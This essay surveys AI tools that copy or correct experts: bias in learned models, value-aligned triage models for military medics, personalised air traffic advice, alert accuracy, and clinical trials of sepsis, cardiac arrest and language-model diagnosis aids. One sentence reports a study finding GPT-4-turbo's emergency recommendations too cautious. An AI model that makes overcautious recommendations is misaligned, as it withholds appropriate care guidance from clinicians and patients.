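Whether a model copies an expert's bias depends on what causes the bias. Alur and colleagues mention a study which found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A model trained to predict sentences from the case files would average out this effect, because the files don't contain football scores. But if doctors take pain less seriously in women, and the records include the patient's sex, a model trained on their judgements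 will learn to do the same. Removing the patient's sex from the records may not solve the problem, because other entries, such as certain diagnoses, can reveal it.

A copy can make a bias worse. If doctors give urgent priority to 55 per cent of men with certain symptoms and 45 per cent of equally ill women, a copy that always gives the doctors' more common decision for each group will give priority to all of the men and none of the women. A copy that shows the percentages instead will keep the gap at ten points. If the hospital later retrains the copy on decisions that doctors made with its help, the bias may grow further.

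Such a bias is easier to look for in a copy than in a doctor. The builders can enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded sex, and see whether the answer changes. A doctor would probably notice that she had just seen the same case. But this test finds only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. To discover that a whole profession overestimates blood loss, the hospital needs measurements of how much blood patients actually lost, and once it has those, it can build an aid that corrects the doctors' estimates.

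### Cases outside the record

An expert's past decisions are a poor guide to situations the expert never faced, and even a large record leaves some out. The score for bleeding patients uses only nine inputs, most of them yes-or-no items or scales with a few steps, but these allow more than 5,000 combinations. The 2,893 patients that Alur and colleagues used to build their 2024 model had 669 of these combinations, and most of the 669 occurred in only a handful of patients. Many of the missing combinations are probably rare or impossible, but a busy hospital will eventually see some of them.

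A weighted sum gives each cue the same weight in every case, including cases unlike the recorded ones. If a faster pulse meant heavier bleeding in the recorded cases, the formula will give a reassuring score to a patient whose pulse has become very slow because his heart is about to stop. A neural network may also give a confident answer in a case unlike any in its training data, and its builders will find that answer harder to predict than the formula's.

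The problem grows when a model makes a series of decisions. One mistake can lead to a situation that the experts usually avoided, so the record contains few examples of how to recover. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake at each step and cannot recover from one, it has about a 40 per cent chance of going wrong within 50 steps. Builders can reduce this risk by having experts also show how to recover from mistakes.

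Software can also check how many recorded cases resemble the current one, and withhold its answer if there are too few. For example, a model of the local fire chiefs' judgements should have given no answer at the burning oil tank.

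## Copying an expert's values and working style

A car hits a thief and a bystander who was trying to stop him. The thief is more badly hurt, and there is only one medic. Some medics would treat the thief first because of his injuries, while others would feel that the bystander had earned priority. They may agree about each person's chances of survival, so better predictions would not resolve their disagreement. A model of many medics' judgements would only show how many of them favour each answer.

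In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) use this case to demonstrate software that can take on different priorities. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to study whether people are more willing to hand such decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), who did part of the research, say in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that the programme's goal is to develop algorithms that can eventually make these decisions without human supervision.

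### Setting a model to one medic's priorities

The researchers begin by measuring a medic's decision-making attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

- **Merit focus:** how far the medic puts patients first or last according to their responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far the medic favours patients from his or her own military unit.
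- **Personal safety:** how far the medic puts his or her own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay:** how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Medics reveal these tendencies by choosing between two unattractive options in short scenarios. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 such choices per person for each scenario. Their own studies used fewer. They smoothed the answers into a probability distribution, which shows a medic's typical choices and how much those choices vary.

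The next step is to make a language model choose as the medic would. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions describing high and low levels of an attribute. For fairness, these described behaviour such as treating everyone alike or favouring friends. To get a decision with high fairness, they ran the model five times with each set of instructions. Each answer given under the "high" instructions counted as a vote for that option, and each answer under the "low" instructions counted as a vote against it.

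A test of this approach used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Without instructions, the best of the four models picked the option that matched the target about half the time. Instructions raised this to 76–80 per cent, and adding voting raised it to 83–86 per cent. One of the four models hardly improved. Cognitive scientists had written the options to make it easy for people to see which attribute each expressed, so the test shows that a model can follow a clearly described priority. Matching a real medic, who has several priorities at once, is harder. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a later method that aims for a target on several attributes together.

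The model first chose to treat the thief because of his injuries. When Ravichandran and colleagues told it to give great weight to moral desert, it chose the bystander, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

These were small models by today's standards. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports tests of newer ones from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families on 1,248 versions of emergency triage cases. The researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates to work out how it weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. If someone treats a patient as urgent whenever the chance of an emergency is above *t*, the implied weights are:

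harm of a missed emergency ÷ harm of a false alarm = (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*

Acting when the probability of an emergency reaches 20 per cent implies that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a false alarm. Without instructions, the weights that models gave to these two errors varied widely, and clinicians could not easily predict them. More capable models generally followed stated priorities better, but not perfectly. The Claude models all moved in the right direction, though usually not as far as the researchers had asked.

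An alignment score then measures how closely the model's choices match the medic's. Cohn and colleagues base theirs on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

*D* = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the medic makes each choice, *q* is how often the model does, and *m* is the average of the two. *D* is 0 if *p* and *q* are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a medic favours his own unit in 80 per cent of close calls. A model that does so in 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.07 from him, and one that does so in 20 per cent has a divergence of 0.28. The first model is better aligned with this medic, whether or not he should favour his own unit.

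### Whom the medics would trust

McVay and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii. They measured the participants' attributes, then showed them decisions by three AI systems: one set close to the participant's own profile, one set far from it, and a baseline with no target. The participants rated how much they trusted each system.

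Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Squaring these figures suggests that alignment explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks larger. Each extra unit on the alignment scale multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system to the baseline by 2.75. For a medic equally likely to choose either system, one more unit would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one to 73 per cent. The practical importance of this effect depends on how hard it is to raise alignment by one unit.

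Participants who were willing to delegate chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. This is strong evidence that they preferred it, but it excludes people who would have delegated to neither system. The measured attributes also predicted how people behaved in virtual reality, including whom they treated and evacuated first and how they reacted to a threat, so the scenarios seem to capture real tendencies.

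Smith and colleagues found a similar effect on trust in a pilot study of 263 civilians. When the AI system made the same triage decision as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations helped most when the system and the participant already agreed, so the explanations seemed to strengthen trust more than create it. None of the participants had medical training, so this is weak evidence about medics.

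In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used DARPA's methods to run a related trial with British military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to the government's announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure the medics' attributes, including merit and affiliation focus and how they weighed the length and quality of patients' remaining lives. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities were either like or unlike their own, and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI system.

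Hiding this kept a general dislike of machines from affecting the answers. But the trial therefore measured willingness to delegate to a like-minded colleague, and medics might answer differently if they knew the colleague was software. The announcement, published in March 2026, gives no results.

### Advice in a controller's own style

Air traffic controllers differ in style as well as in values. When two aircraft converge, a controller chooses which one to turn, whether to turn it left or right, and how much space to leave between them. Conformal advice matches each controller's own choices.

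The MUFASA project tested it with 16 professional controllers in a simulator. The conformal advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, disguised as a machine's. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that the controllers accepted conformal advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. They still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 24 per cent, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

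Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they don't always solve the same problem in the same way, because they distrust machines, or because the display didn't make the advice clear. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with 14 other controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Each controller solved the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times under at least one way of classifying their solutions, but only six always moved the same aircraft. Whether a controller counts as consistent therefore depends on how closely the researchers require the solutions to match.

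The source of the advice and the design of the display made little difference in the simulator, although controllers said in questionnaires that they preferred advice from a person. Only five controllers took part in the test of the source, and the researchers lost some of one controller's data, so distrust of machines remains a possible explanation. The benefit of conformal advice is also less certain than the first study suggests. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports a later experiment in which controllers accepted 77.8 per cent of conformal advice and 66.7 per cent of other advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

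A larger project, MAHALO, compared conformal advice with advice from software that looked for the best solution. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports data from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice on two of the same conflicts. Personal advice matched the individual's habits, group advice matched those of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of habits.

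The researchers also varied how much explanation came with the advice. Controllers saw the suggested course alone, the course with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the course with the diagram and a written reason. After each piece of advice, they rated how much they agreed with it.

| Site and conflict | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, aircraft crossing at 68 degrees | Optimised, over both personal and group |
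| Italy, aircraft crossing at 134 degrees | No overall difference |
| Sweden, aircraft crossing at 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, aircraft crossing at 134 degrees | Personal and group, over optimised |

Personal advice never beat both other kinds, partly because the personal models were poor copies. The researchers had too little data to train a neural network for each controller, so they looked for patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the distance between the aircraft by an average of 1.6 nautical miles when the advice supposedly matched their own habits, and by only 0.5 when it was optimised.

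The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came early and left about seven nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came late and left more than ten. At both sites, controllers mostly responded better to the advice when it left close to their preferred distance. This suggests that matching one important preference may bring much of the benefit of fully copying an individual controller, with far less data.

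Fuller explanations did not make controllers accept more advice overall. If anything, controllers accepted less, probably because the explanations made it easier to see that they disliked the software's target distance. An explanation works as intended when it shows a controller a real difference of opinion and she rejects the advice for that reason.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which presents the project's design guidelines, says that future systems should not aim only to mimic people. A system that copies one controller may also copy inefficient habits. The guidelines recommend software that looks for the best solution, adjusts it to the controller's preferences where feasible and appropriate, and explains itself when it goes against them. They also say that personalised systems generally make controllers more likely to accept advice.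 MAHALO's mixed results support that last claim only weakly, but they support letting each controller set a preferred separation distance.

In an experiment described in the 2025 survey, controllers liked conformal advice best, closely followed by advice that balanced their habits against travel time, and advice that only minimised travel time came last. A compromise can save more time in practice than the fastest solution. For example, if the fastest solution saves 60 seconds of flight but controllers accept it only half the time, it saves 30 seconds on average. A compromise that saves 40 seconds and that controllers accept 80 per cent of the time would save an average of 32. But the survey warns that advice designed to be easy to accept may lead controllers to accept it when it is wrong.

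### Which of a medic's values should a machine copy?

Airlines can measure how much extra time and fuel flights use because of a controller's habits. The triage studies have no similar measure, because the researchers deliberately chose decisions with no agreed right answer. Their results show which system medics would hand decisions to, but not whether patients would do better. A medic with bad priorities would presumably also trust a system that shared those priorities.

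Affiliation focus, the tendency to favour one's own side, is the clearest example of a tendency a machine should probably not copy. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. In the British scenarios, the patients had comparable injuries, so favouring one's own side would only break a tie. But software may also apply the preference when injuries differ. In the case of the thief, the model set to value moral desert put the less badly injured person first.

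A medic under fire may reasonably refuse to run into the open. Software that directs the medic should account for that caution. If the software directs a robot instead, the same caution would leave patients without help and protect nobody.

A medic's preference for searching for more casualties or staying with a patient depends on both values and beliefs. One medic may stay because she feels she must not abandon a patient, and another because he thinks there are few other casualties to find. If his belief is wrong, an AI that copies his choices would repeat the mistake.

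A better aid would separate the expert's values from her estimates of risk, using the kind of calculation in the 2026 triage study. Suppose the trauma doctor from the invented case would call for blood whenever she thought there was at least a 20 per cent chance of heavy bleeding. This means she treats a missed bleed as four times as bad as a wasted transfusion. The aid could keep that weighting but take the probability from a formula fitted to patients' outcomes. If she puts a patient's risk at 10 per cent and a well-tested formula puts it at 30, the aid would recommend blood because 30 per cent is above her threshold.

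Defenders of alignment can reply that trade-offs between lives belong to people who can be held accountable. A medic has to answer to patients, commanders and perhaps a court, while software can't. Software that isn't aligned to anyone's values still isn't neutral, because language models have built-in priorities that clinicians can't easily predict. Since some set of priorities will determine who gets treated first, it seems better for an accountable person to choose it.

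This is a good argument for giving people control over the settings, but a weaker one for inferring those settings from their behaviour. A medic who learns that she tends to favour her own unit might be ashamed of it and want the software to do the opposite. The military medical service also has to answer for its triage rules. A reasonable arrangement would let the service rule out some priorities, such as favouring one's own unit, and let medics see and change their own settings within those limits. Such control also depends on whether anyone can review the software's decisions.

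### Agreeing with a decision or with its reasons

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons. One medic may treat an injured bystander before an injured thief to reward the bystander's courage, and another because the bystander is closer. A system that copied only their choices might have no basis for deciding whom to treat first when the thief is closer.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested how much people care about each kind of agreement. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who cared more about friends than achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show care for the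 friend. Another recommended it because going would be good for the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that friendship also means not overextending oneself.

When participants chose which advisor they would ask, 40 per cent of their choices went to the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, 31 per cent to the one that matched both, and 29 per cent to the one that matched only their decision. They may have wanted to hear a good argument for the other side. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it directly, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice.

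Participants no longer preferred this advisor when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. They also became less willing to use any of the advisors as the advisors' role grew, turning down all three in 12 per cent of cases when they would only ask for advice and in 38 per cent when the advisor would act for them on the same tasks. The dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody was in a hurry, so the percentages won't carry over to combat medics. Still, the results suggest that a medic who wants to test her thinking may need a different system from one who wants to hand over a decision.

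### When to delegate despite different values

Differences in values don't always rule out delegation. People hire financial advisers who know more than they do, even though they would rather not pay the fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of when delegation makes sense, based on how closely the other agent's values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach (the options open to it).

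Handing over every possible decision is very demanding. Even if the agent shares a person's values, she must trust its beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that it expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must come to expect the same:

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

To delegate all her decisions to an agent whose values may differ from hers, a person must also come to share the agent's preferences once she knows what it believes and values. Delegating only one type of decision requires much less, because the benefit of the agent's knowledge may outweigh the harm from its different values.

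Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take the contents, or leave it and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob has learned one of the values that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values and decided for her, she would get 2.33 on average. But suppose Bob is equally likely to value every result 4 higher than she does or every result 3 lower. He sometimes opens a box she would want left shut, and sometimes leaves one she would want opened. Her average then falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more.

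A delegate's access to more options can change whether delegating is worthwhile. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can choose from only three boxes, and her best decisions earn her 0.67 per box on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can choose from those three boxes and two better ones, so he earns 1.9 per box. Even if he kept 1 per box for himself, Alice would get 0.9 by delegating to him, more than she earns on her own.

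An alignment score measures only the first of the three factors. A hospital or army would also need to know how accurate a system's predictions are and what it can do that a medic can't. After an explosion with forty casualties, software connected to sensors on all of them could set priorities for patients whom a lone medic might not reach for an hour. That could justify using the software even if its values differed somewhat from the medic's. But if its settings favoured one unit, it could apply that preference to all forty patients before the medic had finished with the first.

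## Warning an expert who is probably wrong

To build a correcting aid, developers use records of how earlier cases turned out to fit a model that turns the cues in a new case into a probability. They also choose a threshold above which the software alerts somebody, who then decides how to respond. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an aid of this kind on emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, the software recalculated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability crossed the threshold, a warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board.

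### When a disagreement should favour the machine

Suppose the trauma doctor from the invented case and a model both judge whether each of many patients is bleeding heavily, yes or no. The model is right in a share *m* of the cases, the doctor is right in a share *e*, and they disagree in a share *d*. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of all cases where only the model is right, and *b* the share where only the doctor is. Then:

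*a* + *b* = *d*

*a* − *b* = *m* − *e*

The second line holds because the cases that both get right count equally towards *m* and *e*. Adding the two lines gives *a* = (*d* + *m* − *e*) ÷ 2, and dividing by *d* gives the chance that the model is right when they disagree:

*a* ÷ *d* = ½ + (*m* − *e*) ÷ (2*d*)

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent, the answer depends on how often they disagree:

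| Disagreement rate | Model right when they disagree | Only the model right | Only the doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 61% | 13.5% of cases | 8.5% of cases |
| 10% | 75% | 7.5% of cases | 2.5% of cases |

The doctor and the model will disagree in 22 per cent of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, and less often if they tend to get the same patients wrong. If the doctor always deferred to the model, her accuracy would rise by five percentage points in both rows. The model in the top row could help her more, because in 13.5 per cent of all cases it is right and she is wrong. But to get all of that benefit, she would have to recognise the 8.5 per cent of cases in which she should overrule it.

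These are averages over many patients. If the doctor can see something missing from the model's data, such as an unrecorded wound, the 61 per cent figure does not apply to that patient. The formula also fails when there are more than two possible answers, because the doctor and the model may then both be wrong.

The best decision also depends on how much harm each error would do. This doctor treats a missed bleed as four times as bad as a wasted transfusion. Suppose the model's answer is yes, hers is no, and past cases suggest that the model is right in 40 per cent of such disagreements. Withholding blood has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while giving it has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She should give blood even though she is probably right. If their answers are the other way round, she should withhold blood only when the chance that the model is right exceeds 80 per cent. Builders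 therefore need to measure how often the model is right in each kind of disagreement separately.

She also has to decide whether to spend time finding out who is right. In the earlier example, the patient had a 40 per cent chance of heavy bleeding, and a five-minute delay lowered a bleeding patient's chance of survival by 10 points. If the harm builds up evenly, each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average. A perfect check would gain 1.2 points by avoiding needless transfusions, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than a minute and a half. A warning that takes two minutes to understand would do more harm than good here.

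### Why most alerts for rare emergencies are false

An alert can be wrong most of the time even if the model behind it is good. Take a condition that affects 1 per cent of patients, and a model with 80 per cent sensitivity, the share of affected patients it catches, and 95 per cent specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly leaves alone. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition and the model catches 80 of them. It also raises an alert for 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 people:

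share of alerts that are right = 80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

A model that caught every affected patient would raise the share of correct alerts to only 17 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. With a specificity of 99 per cent, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 495, and 45 per cent of alerts would be correct. Builders can usually reach that specificity by raising the alert threshold, but the model will then miss more affected patients.

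The Copenhagen software was used to detect even rarer events, since only 0.7 per cent of the calls it processed were confirmed cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0 per cent and its specificity 97.4 per cent, and 17.8 per cent of its alerts were correct.

### Cardiac arrests on the telephone

Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. When they miss one, nobody tells the caller to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of cardiac arrests and the software recognised 85.0 per cent, so it seemed that the software could help dispatchers recognise more.

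The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Among the 654 confirmed arrests that Blomberg and colleagues analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alerts appeared about 20 seconds sooner.

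This trial was too small to show that the alerts did nothing, though people often cite it as proof of that. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5 per cent of these arrests, so the difference could not have reached ten points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The results are compatible with anything from about two points worse to about seven points better with alerts. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, and may have learned from the alerts what to listen for in calls without them.

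Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with a correct warning on the screen. They had some reason to doubt the warnings, since more than four in five alerts were false. Across all calls, the dispatchers were right about 99.5 per cent of the time and the software about 97.3 per cent, because nearly all calls are not about an arrest. By the disagreement formula, the dispatcher was usually right when the two disagreed.

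That conclusion could be reversed if missing an arrest does much more harm than sending a needless response. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more people who didn't need it, or about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest. An ambulance service may well accept this, because the total number of ambulances sent would have risen by only 2.7 per cent, and a person whose heart has stopped will die without help. But the service should decide in advance how many needless responses it will accept for each extra arrest, because a dispatcher can't work that out while talking to a frightened caller.

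### Warnings with more time to act

In an older trial, staff had hours to respond and the software saved lives without sounding an alarm. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* reports that the trial covered 3,003 very small premature babies in nine intensive care units. When such babies develop sepsis, their heart rate often varies less than usual and occasionally slows for a short time. A program combined these signs into a score showing how many times more likely than usual the baby was to be diagnosed with sepsis within 24 hours. As the diagnosis approached, the average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute, but the score rose visibly.

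The trial's results depended partly on how staff responded to the score. The researchers recall in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* that there were no alarms, thresholds or required actions, so staff could respond as they chose. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that deaths fell from 10.2 to 8.1 per cent, or one fewer for about every 48 babies. Among babies with an infection, deaths fell from 19.6 to 11.8 per cent. The overall figure is more reliable, because the score may have affected which babies the doctors tested and diagnosed.

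The score probably helped because it revealed a pattern that staff could hardly see for themselves. Nurses could also weigh the score against what they noticed at the cot. If it was misleading, they only had to take a second look at the baby, whereas a misleading alert in Copenhagen could send out an ambulance and a doctor.

Alerts can work too. In the randomised trial *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, software identified patients whose heart traces suggested a high risk of death and warned only some of their doctors. Among these patients, 0.2 per cent died of heart problems when their doctors received the warning, compared with 2.4 per cent when they didn't. Because there were few such deaths, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the plausible reduction ranges from 44 to 99 per cent. Patients whose doctors got the warning also received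 more intensive care, which suggests that the doctors acted on it, though the researchers do not fully know why fewer patients died.

The record for sepsis in adults is more mixed. An early model from the records company Epic went into wide use before outsiders had checked it properly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that it caught only 33 per cent of cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were right. A later system, TREWS, monitored more than 590,000 patients in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with sepsis when staff responded to the alert within three hours. But response times were not assigned at random, so staff may have responded faster to patients whose infection was obvious and easy to treat, or on wards that were less busy and gave better care overall.

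Randomised studies of alerts mostly show faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a trial in a Thai hospital where a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another study, of 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the others. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, since getting the drug to the patient was the pharmacist's job.

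One very large trial did report fewer deaths, with an alert based on a simple rule instead of machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the design, in which 45 wards switched on the alert in random order over ten two-month periods, and both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each alert. The published conclusion was that the alert reduced mortality within 90 days. A critic at Sensible Medicine objects that the trial counted only in-hospital deaths, and that the results paper never discusses whether the absolute difference was large enough to matter.

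Most sepsis models have weaker support than any of these. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured patient outcomes in real use.

### Which patients doctors test for heart attacks

Before building an aid to correct its experts, a hospital should find out whether they make mistakes that a model could predict. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) did this for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They trained a model to estimate each emergency patient's risk, then looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk or left untested despite a high one.

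Such a mismatch doesn't prove the doctor was wrong. She may have seen something not in the records, like the doctors who had information about bleeding patients that the risk score didn't include. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients. Patients with a predictably low risk gained nothing from the tests, so the doctors were testing too many of them.

Untested patients are harder to study because they have no test result. The researchers compared hospital shifts, because doctors on some shifts test more patients than on others. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by luck, so similar patients get different amounts of testing. The comparison confirmed that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

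A doctor who earns money from tests or fears being sued might test too many people, but neither motive would explain why she also misses patients who need testing. The researchers think doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. This is close to the attribute substitution that Kahneman described, with doctors answering "does this look like a heart attack?" instead of "how likely is a heart attack?". Telling doctors to test less would cut waste but could leave even more high-risk patients untested. A model that ranks patients by risk could address both problems, though the study doesn't show that doctors would follow it.

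### Language models and emergency doctors

Language models can read doctors' notes, so they can advise on far more conditions than a model built for a single disease. They have improved quickly. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and Kornblith, 2024) found that GPT-4-turbo's emergency department recommendations were less accurate than a resident doctor's, and too cautious.

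Two years later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported the opposite for diagnosis. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors the written records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston, at three stages of their care. Two other doctors scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who or what had written them, and could almost never tell. The table shows how often each list contained the correct diagnosis or a very close one:

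| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when there was the least information and the most urgency. The model dates from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. In a 2026 study from a Chinese hospital, *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, three models got the main diagnosis right in 86 to 90 per cent of 154 real emergency cases, compared with 77.5 per cent for 15 junior doctors.

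We can fairly conclude that language models can beat emergency doctors at diagnosing from a written record. But the doctors who wrote those records had already chosen what to ask and examine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the Boston task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues agree that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and what to do immediately. In a separate test on teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

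A newer study, *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), made language models gather information for themselves. The models and four Chinese emergency doctors worked through 307 recorded cases of chest pain. Four models scored higher than the doctors' 33.6 per cent on a measure of diagnosis, and the doctors ran up the highest costs. The cases were translated and adapted for China, which may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. The models often based their diagnosis on a single test result. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Emergency doctors start from the patient's history and watch how the results change. So doctors may rely too much on chest pain and models on one blood test. If so, each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

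Results from live care are much less impressive. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half had a language model that automatically checked their notes during the consultation. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but this was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Officers with the AI did write better notes and treatment plans.

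These were ordinary clinics, where most patients recover whatever the officer does, so an emergency department might benefit more. Evidence from emergency departments is still limited. At Rambam hospital in Haifa, a system called Shaked suggests diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. Its developers told Ynetnews in *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) that it had shortened the time to admit patients by an hour. A pilot study published the next month, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, found that the system was safe to introduce, but doctors used it less and less over four weeks.

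### Why a more accurate model may not help the expert

How much an expert gains from a model depends on when she changes her mind. Suppose the trauma doctor switches to the model's answer in a share *x* of the disagreements where it is right, and a share *y* of those where it is wrong. Her accuracy becomes:

*e* + *x* · *a* − *y* · *b*

With the figures from the top row of the first table, where she is right 85 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, this gives:

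| Switches when the model is right | Switches when it is wrong | Her accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 84.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

In the second row, she does slightly worse with the model than she would alone, even though the model is better than she is. In the third, she does better than either would alone because she can usually tell which of them is right. Persuading her to trust the model more would help only if it raised *x* by enough to make up for any rise in *y*.

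Brodeur and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments that show doctors may gain little from using an accurate model. On a set of difficult written diagnoses, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, doctors with GPT-4 had 76, and doctors with ordinary reference tools had 74. On questions about how to treat patients, GPT-4 alone scored 42 per cent, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41, and doctors without it scored 34. Wei Xing, a statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre, suspects that doctors in the treatment experiment deferred to the AI without thinking for themselves. Over-reliance may partly explain the treatment results, but doctors in the diagnosis experiment seem to have used GPT-4 far too little.

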